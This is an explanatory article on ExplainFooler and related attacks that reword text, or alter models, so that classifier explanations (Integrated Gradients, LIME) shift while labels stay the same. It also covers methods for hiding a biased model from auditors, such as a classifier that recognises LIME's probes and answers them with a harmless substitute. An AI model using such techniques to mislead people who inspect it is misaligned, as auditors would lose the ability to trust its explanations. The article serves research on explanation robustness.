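# ExplainFooler: how small word changes alter the explanations of text classifiers

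## Word-importance explanations and what makes one fragile

ExplainFooler is an algorithm that tests how stable the explanations of text classifiers are. It replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms, looking for a version that gets the same label from the classifier but a clearly different explanation of which words mattered. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the algorithm in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* and ran it against two popular explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME.

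A text classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. One review in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues reads "a sometimes tedious film", and the classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.98. An attribution helps explain this label by giving each word a score for how much it counted towards the prediction. Here a reader would expect "tedious" to score highest. If "film" did instead, the reader would have reason to suspect that the model had learned a chance pattern in its training data.

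Attributions have helped researchers find classifiers that rely on accidental patterns in their training data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The attribution for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Researchers could not have found this problem from the accuracy figure alone. But anyone who uses attributions in this way assumes that the scores reflect how the model behaves on similar texts, and that replacing a word with a synonym would not change them much.

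### Integrated Gradients

A neural classifier first turns each word of a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The model's confidence in a class is a function F of all those numbers, and the gradient of F gives the rate at which the confidence changes when one of them changes slightly. The obvious way to attribute the output is to use the gradient at the input, but this fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for all of the output.

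Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients all the way to the input. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and draws a straight line from x′ to the real input x. The score of the i-th input number is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral averages the gradient along the line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the distance between baseline and input. In the one-variable example, with 0 as the baseline, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property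 that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. Using 20 to 300 points usually brings the sum within 5% of the true value, and users can check the approximation using completeness. Sinha and colleagues used 50 points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros, but Sinha and colleagues used the embedding of the padding token, a filler symbol added to bring texts to equal length. The method scores each number in a word's embedding, and the sum of those scores is the word's score. The standard BERT language model uses embeddings of 768 numbers, so "a sometimes tedious film" yields 3,072 scores, which are added up within each word to give four word scores.

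Nothing in this calculation is random. For the same model, text, baseline and number of steps, IG returns the same attribution every time.

### LIME

IG needs access to the model's gradients. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, needs only the model's outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe its default version for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. The program randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, and which ones, then removes every occurrence of them. It sends the shortened text to the classifier and records its confidence, repeating this 5,000 times by default. Shortened versions of the film review might include "a film", "sometimes tedious" and "tedious". If the confidence in "negative" stays high whenever "tedious" remains and drops whenever it is deleted, LIME gives the word a high score.

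To get the scores, LIME fits a linear surrogate, a simple model in which every word that is present adds a fixed amount to the confidence. The fitted amounts β are the attribution. They minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j\,\big(y_j - \beta^\top z_j\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where z_j is a row of ones and zeros marking which words survived in the j-th shortened text, and y_j is the classifier's confidence on it. The last term discourages large coefficients and hardly matters at the default settings. The weight π_j makes texts close to the original count for more: a version of the review with one word missing gets a weight of 0.87, a version with three missing only 0.14.

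Because the deletions are random, two runs of LIME on the same text and model can give different scores. A four-word review has only 15 shortened versions, which 5,000 draws cover many times over, but a text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof requires rises very steeply with the number of distinct words. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *S-LIME* (2021) reports that repeated runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset changed even the order of the top three features. Sinha and colleagues ran LIME with 500 samples, a tenth of the default, so the size of this noise matters a good deal for their results.

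### Fragile explanations in images

When someone rewords a text, then, a LIME attribution may shift partly by chance, whereas a shift in an IG attribution must come from the rewording. The term for an attribution that shifts too easily comes from research on images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if someone can produce a second image that a person cannot tell from the original, that gets the same predicted label, and that nonetheless gets a substantially different interpretation. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that solves

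$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label}$$

Here I(x) is the attribution, D measures how far two attributions differ, and ε caps the change to any single pixel.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried this on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. With random noise capped at ε = 8, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. Deliberately designed changes altered the explanations far more. The labels stayed the same throughout, and the confidence barely changed. Of the three attribution methods tested, IG was the hardest to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

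On one account, this fragility comes from curvature in the model's output. Gradient-based attributions depend on the slope of that output. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so an attacker can't alter it by changing the input. The output of a deep network curves sharply, so a tiny change to the input can produce a very different slope. If this account is right, the explanation method may be working correctly and the fault may lie with the network. Much of the dispute over what ExplainFooler proves is about that possibility.

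An attacker can even choose what the new explanation will be. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog until its explanation matched that of a cat picture. Their search minimised both the distance to the target explanation and the change in the network's output. The attack worked on six explanation methods, including IG, and no classification changed in tests on 100 images per method.

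These attacks alter the input, but other researchers have altered the model instead. Heo, Joo and Moon point out in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that an altered model misleads explanations across a whole dataset, with no need to tamper with each image. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that LIME probes a model with randomly altered inputs, which look so unlike real data that a second classifier can learn to recognise them. They built a model that classified real criminal defendants by race alone but passed anything resembling a probe to a harmless substitute, so LIME's attributions described the substitute.

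Gradients can be manipulated in a similar way. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a BERT sentiment classifier with a small "facade" network, which has almost no effect on predictions but produces large gradients on chosen words. The merged model agreed with the original on 99% of predictions, but the share of sentences in which a plain gradient attribution ranked the first word highest rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. For IG, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, because IG gives equal attributions to models with equal outputs, and the outputs of these two models were nearly equal. The IG share reached 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients.

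An attack of this kind requires control of the model, so the attacker is typically a developer with something to hide from an auditor. ExplainFooler changes the input instead, so in principle anyone who writes text that the model will process could use it. Because the model stays the same, the results also have some relevance for users who face no attacker but encounter the same content in different words.

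### From pixels to words

The definition of fragility cannot be applied to text unchanged. People don't notice a small change to many pixels in an image. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that readers can see every change to a sentence, and that replacing a single word can drastically alter its meaning. Words are also discrete, so an attacker has to try out whole words and cannot adjust them slightly along a gradient, as is possible with pixels.

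Since readers can see word changes, the changes must instead keep the meaning close to the original, which programs can only approximate. They use word embeddings adjusted so that synonyms lie near each other, checks that the part of speech stays the same, and models that compare whole sentences. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge texts altered this way. The volunteers assigned the original sentiment 92.3% of the time, but when they rated how alike the two versions were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the average was 2.23, which is closer to the middle of the scale than to "very similar".

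If two pictures look identical to a person, a large difference between their explanations is plainly odd. The same inference is weaker for text, because a rewording can shift the meaning, and a good explanation method may then have good reason to return a different explanation. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) also raises this difficulty. In the film review, ExplainFooler first replaces "tedious" with "exasperating". The label stays negative and the confidence slips only from 0.98 to 0.97, but the criticism changes from the film being boring to it being annoying.

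The method of swapping words came from attacks on predictions. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), finds the words that matter most to a classifier and replaces them with synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. On a set of short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5% while altering 16.7% of the words on average. ExplainFooler uses much of the same method, but tries to change the explanation while keeping the label. It discards any reworded version (the perturbed text) whose label differs from that of the original input (the seed text), and among the rest it favours the one whose attribution has changed most.

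Sanchit Sinha, Hanjie Chen, Arshdeep Sekhon, Yangfeng Ji and Yanjun Qi, all of the University of Virginia, published the work in November 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. Sinha had already reported results for the models DistilBERT and RoBERTa in a master's thesis of the same title, dated 27 April 2021. The workshop paper added a version of BERT trained to withstand TextFooler.

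Sinha and colleagues are concerned about people who rely on explanations in fields such as medicine and finance. They write that an adversary could draw a reader's attention away from the relevant words or towards others of the adversary's choosing. ExplainFooler only pushes the attribution away from where it started. It does not steer attention to a chosen word, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues steered explanations towards target images. Even so, such tampering would be hard to catch, because someone monitoring the model's labels would find them unchanged.

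## How ExplainFooler chooses its word changes

ExplainFooler takes a seed text and produces a series of perturbed texts, the first with one word changed, the second with two, and so on until about half the words are different. For each number of changes, it picks the text whose attribution is furthest from the seed's, of the versions it finds.

Sinha and colleagues built ExplainFooler on TextAttack, an open-source Python library from the same research group. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divide an attack on a language model into four parts. A transformation proposes changes, constraints reject unsuitable ones, a goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, and a search method picks which proposals to try. The library contains 16 published attacks in this form, and a researcher can make a new one by replacing a single part. ExplainFooler uses the same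 transformation, types of constraint and ordering of words as TextFooler, but has a different goal.

### Which words to change first

The program first ranks the words of the seed text by a method called leave-one-out. It deletes one word, runs the classifier on the rest and records how far the confidence in the label has moved. For a text X with the label Y, the importance of the word w is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

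where F_Y is the classifier's confidence in Y and the second term is that confidence with w deleted. Suppose that deleting "tedious" from "a sometimes tedious film" cut the confidence in "negative" from 0.98 to 0.40, and that deleting "sometimes" cut it only to 0.95. The two words would score 0.58 and 0.03, and the search would begin with "tedious". In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues add a further term for deletions that flip the label, equal to the rise in confidence in the new label.

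ExplainFooler tries to replace words in order of their leave-one-out scores, starting with the highest. Leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, but it measures a word's effect on the prediction, and replacing the word with the largest effect will not necessarily change an IG or LIME attribution most. The order suits TextFooler, which is designed to flip the label with as few changes as possible. ExplainFooler has to keep the label the same, yet it starts with the words most likely to flip it. This order may still help because influential words tend to account for much of the attribution, so there is more score to shift. Sinha and colleagues report no test of any other order.

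### Finding and filtering substitutes

The program looks up the top-ranked word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of counter-fitted embeddings. Ordinary word embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so opposites such as "good" and "bad" end up near each other. Counter-fitting, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The program uses these embeddings only to find substitutes and does not change the classifier's own embeddings.

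Each neighbour yields one new version of the text, which must satisfy five constraints. The program may not change the same word twice or change stop words, which are common function words on a fixed list. The substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word and lie within a set distance of it in the counter-fitted space. Finally, the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, must produce sufficiently similar lists for the old and new versions of the whole sentence.

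"Sufficiently similar" usually means a minimum cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Stricter minimums can make an attack succeed much less often. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) raised TextFooler's minimums and added a grammar checker, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

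Sinha and colleagues set the sentence threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.5. They call this a "maximum" but almost certainly mean a minimum, because a maximum would reject close paraphrases of the seed. The code in TextAttack keeps a version only if its similarity is at least the threshold. Elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues describe the same constraint as a cap on the difference between the two sentences. If difference means one minus similarity, a difference of at most 0.5 is a similarity of at least 0.5.

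Even as a minimum, 0.5 is loose because it allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two sentence embeddings, while the version of TextFooler in TextAttack allows up to about 29 degrees. That version also skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words. If ExplainFooler kept this setting, it did not apply the check to reviews as short as "a sometimes tedious film".

The program runs the classifier on the versions that satisfy the constraints and keeps as candidates those whose predicted label is unchanged.

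### Recomputing the attribution

The program runs IG or LIME again for every candidate. BERT and related models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and IG scores each piece separately, so replacing a common word with a rare one can lengthen the list of scores. The program therefore has to merge the pieces back into words before it can compare two lists word by word.

When a word splits into several pieces, Sinha and colleagues give the word the piece score with the largest absolute value and keep its sign. They also considered averaging the scores, but positive and negative scores can cancel out. For example, if two pieces have scores of 0.5 and −0.4, the average is 0.05, which makes the word look irrelevant, while the chosen method gives 0.5.

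The paper's rule breaks completeness, the property that IG scores add up to the change in the model's output, because it replaces the two pieces' combined contribution of 0.1 with 0.5. The merged score can also jump. Pieces with scores of 0.5 and −0.49 give a word score of 0.5, while pieces with scores of 0.5 and −0.51 give −0.51, so a change of 0.02 in one piece turns a word that supports the label into one that opposes it. A search that rewards large changes in the attribution will tend to pick up such jumps.

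### Two measures of distance

To choose among the candidates, the program needs a single number for how far each attribution has moved from the seed's. Sinha and colleagues offer two such measures and run the attack separately with each. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of scores:

$$L_2(I_1, I_2) = \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (i_{1,t} - i_{2,t})^2}$$

where i₁,ₜ and i₂,ₜ are the scores that the two attributions give to position t.

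The other measure, delta LOM, uses the location of mass (LOM), which is the average position of the words in a text, weighted by their scores:

$$\mathrm{LOM}(I) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} t\, i_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} i_t}, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{LOM}(I_1, I_2) = \big|\mathrm{LOM}(I_1) - \mathrm{LOM}(I_2)\big|$$

LOM is the average position of the words, weighted by their scores. Sinha and colleagues adapted the idea from Ghorbani and colleagues' work on images.

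In a text of four words at positions 0 to 3, the seed's attribution might be (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and a candidate's (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), so weight has moved from the second word to the third. The seed's LOM is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The candidate's is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7, so the delta LOM is 0.4. Only two scores differ, each by 0.4, so the L2 distance is √(0.16 + 0.16), or about 0.57.

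Both measures detect the change here, but LOM can miss a complete reversal because it reduces a whole attribution to one number. For example, if the attribution changes from (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), all the weight moves from the outer words to the inner ones. LOM is 1.5 in both cases, so delta LOM is zero, even though the L2 distance is 1.

Delta LOM can also be large when the words keep their order of importance. The attributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.97, 0.02, 0.007, 0.003) rank the four words identically, but their LOMs are 1.0 and 0.043. The difference of about 0.96 is more than twice the delta LOM of the first example, where the top word changed. The L2 distance has the same problem to a lesser degree, at 0.67 for this pair and 0.57 for the pair with different top words.

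The most serious problem is negative scores, which both IG and LIME produce whenever a word counts against the label. Treating LOM as a balance point assumes that all weights are positive. For the scores (0.6, −0.5, 0.3, −0.3), the weighted positions add up to −0.8 and the scores to 0.1, so LOM is −8, which is eight places before the start of the sentence. Changing the last score from −0.3 to −0.35 moves LOM to −19. Delta LOM is then 11, although the L2 distance is only 0.05. A search that maximises delta LOM may therefore favour candidates whose scores cancel out over candidates whose explanations look different to a reader. Using the absolute value of every score in both the numerator and the denominator would have kept LOM within the sentence.

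Delta LOM does have the advantage of ignoring the overall size of the scores. If every score in (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) is halved, each word keeps its share and LOM stays at 1.3, but the L2 distance rises from 0 to 0.32. This matters for IG, whose scores shrink together when the model's output falls towards its value at the baseline. For LIME, Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each attribution by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared scores, so that every attribution has a norm of 1. They mention this step only for LIME, but a tutorial on the same library, TextAttack's *Explain Attacking BERT models using CAptum*, also applies it to IG scores.

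### From one swap to the next

After comparing the candidates, the program stores the one with the largest distance as the result for that number of changed words. It then moves to the next word in the ranking. With delta LOM as the measure, the film review went through three swaps:

| Words changed | Text | Delta LOM from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a sometimes tedious film | 0 |
| 1 | a sometimes exasperating film | 0.82 |
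| 2 | a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.92 |
| 3 | a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.95 |

The label stays negative throughout, but the model's confidence falls. The first swap causes nearly all of the movement, shifting the balance point by a little less than one position. The formula also counts the full stop and the two special markers that the model adds at the start and end of a text, so the positions here run from 0 to 6. Delta LOM is an absolute difference, so readers cannot tell from it whether the weight moved left or right. The last version contains "a occasionally" because "a" is a stop word, which the program could not change to "an".

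Three of the four words have changed, although Sinha and colleagues limit changes to 50% because, they say, a sentence starts to lose its meaning beyond that point. This may have happened because their pseudocode checks the proportion before each swap and continues if it is at most 50%, so a four-word text with two changes can still get a third.

In this example, each version keeps the swaps of the one before. Other examples from Sinha and colleagues don't, so the program must carry forward some losing candidates as well as the latest winner. One review begins "it's a charming and often affecting journey". The version with one word changed replaces "charming" with "alluring". The version with two words changed replaces "charming" with "beautifull" (misspelt) and "affecting" with "afflicted". Since the program may not change the same word twice, it can't have built the two-word version on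 the one-word winner.

It is unclear how many altered texts ExplainFooler carries forward from one word to the next. Keeping all of them would be impractical, because 50 substitutes per word allow up to 2,500 combinations for two words and 125,000 for three. The pseudocode doesn't resolve this, because it applies every change to the original sentence and, read literally, would never produce a text with two changes.

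Changing more words does not always move the attribution further from the seed's. Sinha and colleagues write that delta LOM gradually increases as more words change, and it does in their examples with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. But for the review "it's slow very, very slow" on RoBERTa, a more extensively trained relative of BERT, the best delta LOM was 0.78 with one word changed, 0.73 with two, 0.31 with three and 0.39 with four. ExplainFooler must change one more word at each level, even if the best resulting text has an attribution closer to the seed's than the best text with fewer changes.

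### What the search costs

TextFooler runs the classifier once on each version it tries and stops as soon as the label flips. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 runs against BERT for film reviews of about 20 words. ExplainFooler has no such stopping point and must compute a new explanation for every candidate. With Sinha and colleagues' settings, one IG attribution takes 50 gradient calculations and one LIME attribution takes 500 runs of the classifier.

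For a 20-word review, changing ten words with 50 substitutes each gives up to 500 candidates, even if the program builds on only one version at each step. These require up to 25,000 gradient calculations for IG, or 250,000 classifier runs for LIME. The real figures are lower because the constraints remove many versions first. TextAttack also saves time by storing the model's output for every text already examined, which made one earlier attack five times faster, according to Morris and colleagues. But it stores predictions and constraint-check results, while most of ExplainFooler's computation goes into the explanations.

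This amount of computation helps to explain why Sinha and colleagues gave LIME so few samples, and it also limited what they could test. Film reviews from IMDB average 215 words in the data that Jin and colleagues used. By the same arithmetic, a review of that length could need more than 2.6 million classifier runs with LIME. Sinha and colleagues cut the number of IMDB reviews for LIME from 500 to 100, and in the end they published IMDB results only for IG.

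## How far the explanations moved, and how much of that was noise

Sinha and colleagues ran ExplainFooler on three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews and IMDB contains whole film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news items labelled world, sports, business, or science and technology. The researchers took 500 texts from each dataset, except for LIME on IMDB, where they took 100, and left out texts of one or two words.

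ExplainFooler attacked three classifiers: DistilBERT, RoBERTa and an adversarially trained BERT. To make BERT harder to fool, the researchers trained it with examples that TextFooler generated from its training texts (10,000 each for AG News and IMDB, all of them for SST-2). They included this model to find out whether fragile explanations come from the model or from the explanation method.

As a control for the L2 and delta LOM searches, Sinha and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead of the one whose attribution moved most. A randomly picked text still satisfies the language constraints and keeps its label, so the control shows how far an ordinary synonym swap moves an explanation when the swap isn't chosen for that effect.

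### Two scores for how much survives

Sinha and colleagues judged the results with two further measures, both of which equal 1 when nothing has changed. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two attributions rank the words:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. If the top two words of a four-word review trade places, ρ falls to 0.8. In a 20-word review the same exchange leaves it at 0.998. Sinha and colleagues set negative values to zero, on the grounds that they make no sense here and would drag down the average. This makes the explanations look slightly more stable than they are. Unrelated attributions of 20-word texts would average about 0.09 instead of 0.

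The second measure, top-50% intersection, takes the half of the words with the largest absolute scores in each attribution and gives the share of words that the two halves have in common. Two unrelated attributions would score about 0.5 by chance, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Results for Integrated Gradients

Sinha and colleagues grouped the perturbed texts by the share of words changed, in steps of ten percentage points. These are the average rank correlations for IG on SST-2 in the first and last groups:

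| Model | Words changed | L2 search | Delta LOM search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | under 10% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT | 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | under 10% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | 40–50% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Adversarially trained BERT | under 10% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained BERT | 40–50% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

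In the workshop paper's abstract, Sinha and colleagues report that both measures drop by over 20% when less than 10% of the words change. The table supports this for rank correlation, but random selection alone accounts for much of the drop. For DistilBERT, the L2 search lowers the correlation by 0.35, and random selection lowers it by 0.20. Delta LOM lowers it by only 0.02 more than random selection does.

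The search adds even less on the other measure, the top-50% intersection. With under 10% of words changed, the intersection for DistilBERT is 0.77 with L2, 0.78 with delta LOM and 0.81 with random selection. With 40–50% changed, the figures are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.62.

IG involves no randomness, so the drop under random selection isn't measurement noise. Replacing an influential word with an arbitrary near-synonym is enough to reorder the scores this much. That makes the search look less impressive, but it should worry users of IG more, because their explanations can shift without an attacker.

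The search's advantage over random selection varies a lot between datasets. On IMDB with DistilBERT and under 10% of words changed, both searches lower the correlation to 0.69, and random selection lowers it to 0.71. On AG News with the same model, even the L2 search only lowers it to 0.81, short of the 20% drop. Delta LOM is sometimes the stronger target. On AG News with RoBERTa, it lowers the correlation to 0.68, compared with 0.73 for L2 and 0.82 for random selection.

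The fall from the first group to the last is harder to interpret, because the groups contain different texts. A single swap changes less than 10% of a text only if the text has at least 11 words. "A sometimes tedious film" first appears in the 20–30% group, with one word changed. Short texts are therefore more common in the later groups, and in short texts a small exchange of ranks lowers the correlation much more. Sinha and colleagues mention this problem as a reason for removing the very shortest texts, but it still affects a four-word review. Comparisons within a row of the table are safer, since all three methods choose from candidates for similar texts.

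The adversarially trained BERT has the lowest rank correlation of the three models in every IG comparison, across three datasets, five groups and three ways of choosing the candidate. Training the model to keep its labels under synonym swaps evidently did not make its IG explanations stable. It is unclear whether the training made them worse, because Sinha and colleagues give no results for an ordinary BERT, and the correlations might have been low before the training.

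Some of this model's figures also look wrong. On AG News, the L2 search reportedly lowers its top-50% intersection to 0.19, while random selection never lowers it below 0.58. A score of 0.19 would mean that about four in five important words had moved to the less important half, which is much worse than chance. The figures in that column are close to the model's rank correlations on the same dataset, so the two may have been mixed up.

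### Results for LIME

LIME's rank correlations on SST-2 look similar to IG's. For DistilBERT with under 10% of words changed, they are 0.64 with L2, 0.70 with delta LOM and 0.79 with random selection. At 40–50%, they fall to 0.23, 0.29 and 0.46. The preprint's table of top-50% intersections for LIME on SST-2 matches its rank correlation table in all 45 cells. Many of the values are far below 0.5, which suggests that the rank correlations were printed twice and the intersections are missing.

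On AG News, random selection sometimes moves LIME's explanations more than the attack does. For RoBERTa with 30–40% of words changed, both searches lower the correlation to 0.51, while random selection lowers it to 0.36. This can happen because the searches maximise a distance between scores, not a change in the words' ranking, but it is still a strange result for an attack that works. The tables don't give the number of texts in each group or a margin of error. For the adversarially trained BERT on AG News, L2 does barely better than random selection in any group (0.70 against 0.72 in the first), while delta LOM does much better in the later groups.

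LIME's scores also vary by chance from run to run, especially with the 500 samples that Sinha and colleagues used, and random selection does not fully control for this. If 30 candidates all had the same true attribution, LIME would still return 30 slightly different lists of scores. The search would choose the list that had moved furthest by chance, while a randomly chosen list would usually have moved less. Part of the gap between the attack and its control could therefore be noise as well.

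### Rerunning LIME on unchanged text

One way to measure the noise is to explain the same text several times and see how much the explanation changes. Burger and colleagues did this in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*. They also criticised ExplainFooler's design, arguing that running LIME with 500 samples makes it look much less stable than it is, and that replacing the top-ranked words will naturally change an explanation.

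Texts from three datasets were explained with LIME using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples per explanation, and each result was compared with the explanation from LIME's default of 5,000. Similarity averaged 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms (29 words on average), 82% for short texts from a gender bias dataset (11 words) and 71.5% for IMDB reviews (230 words). On IMDB, small changes in the number of samples made a large difference when it was below about 4,000.

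These tests did not go as low as 500 samples, but the trend strongly suggests there would be more noise at that level. The criticism would apply most to long texts, for which Sinha and colleagues published no LIME results. SST-2 and AG News texts are much shorter, and Burger and colleagues found that short texts stay quite stable at sampling rates well below the default. However, Burger and colleagues still used 1,500 samples for their 11-word texts, three times as many as ExplainFooler used for any text.

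Their objection to changing the top-ranked words is also partly valid. In a later paper, *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) point out that replacing one highly ranked word, even with a direct synonym, can drastically alter the measured similarity. One cause is that many measures compare lists of words, so "tedious" counts as missing once "exasperating" has replaced it. ExplainFooler avoids this by comparing scores position by position, though the new word may still warrant a different score.

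### XAIFooler

Burger and colleagues designed their own attack, XAIFooler, to avoid both problems. It never replaces the top-ranked words of the original explanation, and it runs LIME with 1,500 to 4,500 samples, depending on text length. It goes through the remaining words in order of their effect on the prediction and accepts a synonym only if the explanation moves further from the original. In one example, a classifier diagnoses peptic ulcers from a patient's description. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moves "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place in the explanation to eleventh without changing the diagnosis.

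XAIFooler compares explanations by rank-biased overlap (RBO). For two ranked lists A and B, this measure takes the top word of each, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and works out what share of the words the lists have in common at each depth d:

$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

where A with the subscript :d stands for the first d words of A, and k is the greatest depth. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more of the weight on the top of the list. With p = 0.5, exchanging the first and second words lowers RBO by 0.50, while exchanging the third and fourth lowers it by only 0.04. In a four-word text, Spearman's correlation falls by 0.2 in both cases. RBO is closer to how people use explanations, since they mostly look at the first few words.

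Burger and colleagues compared XAIFooler with four alternatives: rerunning LIME on the unchanged text, swapping words at random, and two versions of XAIFooler guided by delta LOM or L2 distance instead of RBO. For DistilBERT, the top words of the original explanation changed rank by these amounts on average:

| Dataset | LIME rerun | Random swaps | Delta LOM | L2 | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
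| Gender bias | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Symptoms | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.18 | 2.98 | 3.95 |
| IMDB | 4.92 | 5.90 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 10.43 |

On IMDB, the version guided by delta LOM moved the top words less than running LIME again did. The same happened in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and in the other four delta LOM moved them about as much as the reruns or slightly more. Burger and colleagues explain that the balance point often moved a long way after very few swaps, without much change in the ranking. This fits delta LOM's weak IG results on SST-2. L2 distance did much better, moving the top words more than the reruns did in all nine combinations.

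The L2 result is good evidence that rewording can move LIME explanations by more than sampling noise, even when the most important words stay in place. It doesn't make ExplainFooler's exact LIME figures reliable, because they come from a noisier setting. The comparison with reruns also somewhat favors the attacks, because a search examines many explanations and keeps an extreme one. A stricter test would compare the attack's result with the most different of an equal number of reruns, but Burger and colleagues do not report one. Random swaps don't have this problem because they involve no search for a large change. On IMDB, they moved the top words only about one place more than a rerun did, so for long texts most of the movement under ordinary rewording may be noise. On the short gender bias texts, they moved the top words more than twice as far as a rerun did.

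### Measures that exaggerate instability

LIME's apparent instability also depends on the measure used to compare explanations. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of attack with nine similarity measures, counting an attack as successful once the similarity fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 50% on the symptom texts, the attack succeeded 98% of the time under the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words the two lists share by the number of distinct words across both lists. It succeeded 24% of the time under RBO with p = 0.5.

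In one example from *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024), the attack changes "a lot of heartburn" to "a lots of heartburn" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remains the top word in the explanation by a wide margin. The two explanations are 75% similar by RBO, but 10% similar by a measure that checks whether each position holds exactly the same word. The paper adds that LIME's natural variation alone can be large enough to affect a sensitive measure.

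The 2025 study then gave partial credit when a word's replacement was close in meaning. The success rate fell from 98% to 8% under the Jaccard index and from 92% to zero under Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each word has moved. It stayed at 24% under RBO. Most of the apparent successes under the first two measures had come from counting synonyms as different words.

These percentages don't carry over to ExplainFooler, which matches words by position and uses Spearman's correlation, not the footrule. But the correlation has a related fault, because it counts every rank equally. A long text contains many words with scores close to zero, and a tiny change can reorder them. An average correlation of 0.65 may therefore reflect a lot of shuffling among words that no reader would look at. The top-50% intersection hardly helps, because half of a long text is still many words.

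### Evidence without sampling noise

The objections about sampling do not undermine the IG results. The difference between 0.65 under the L2 search and 0.80 under random selection comes from the choice of words, apart from any jumps caused by the rule for merging word pieces.

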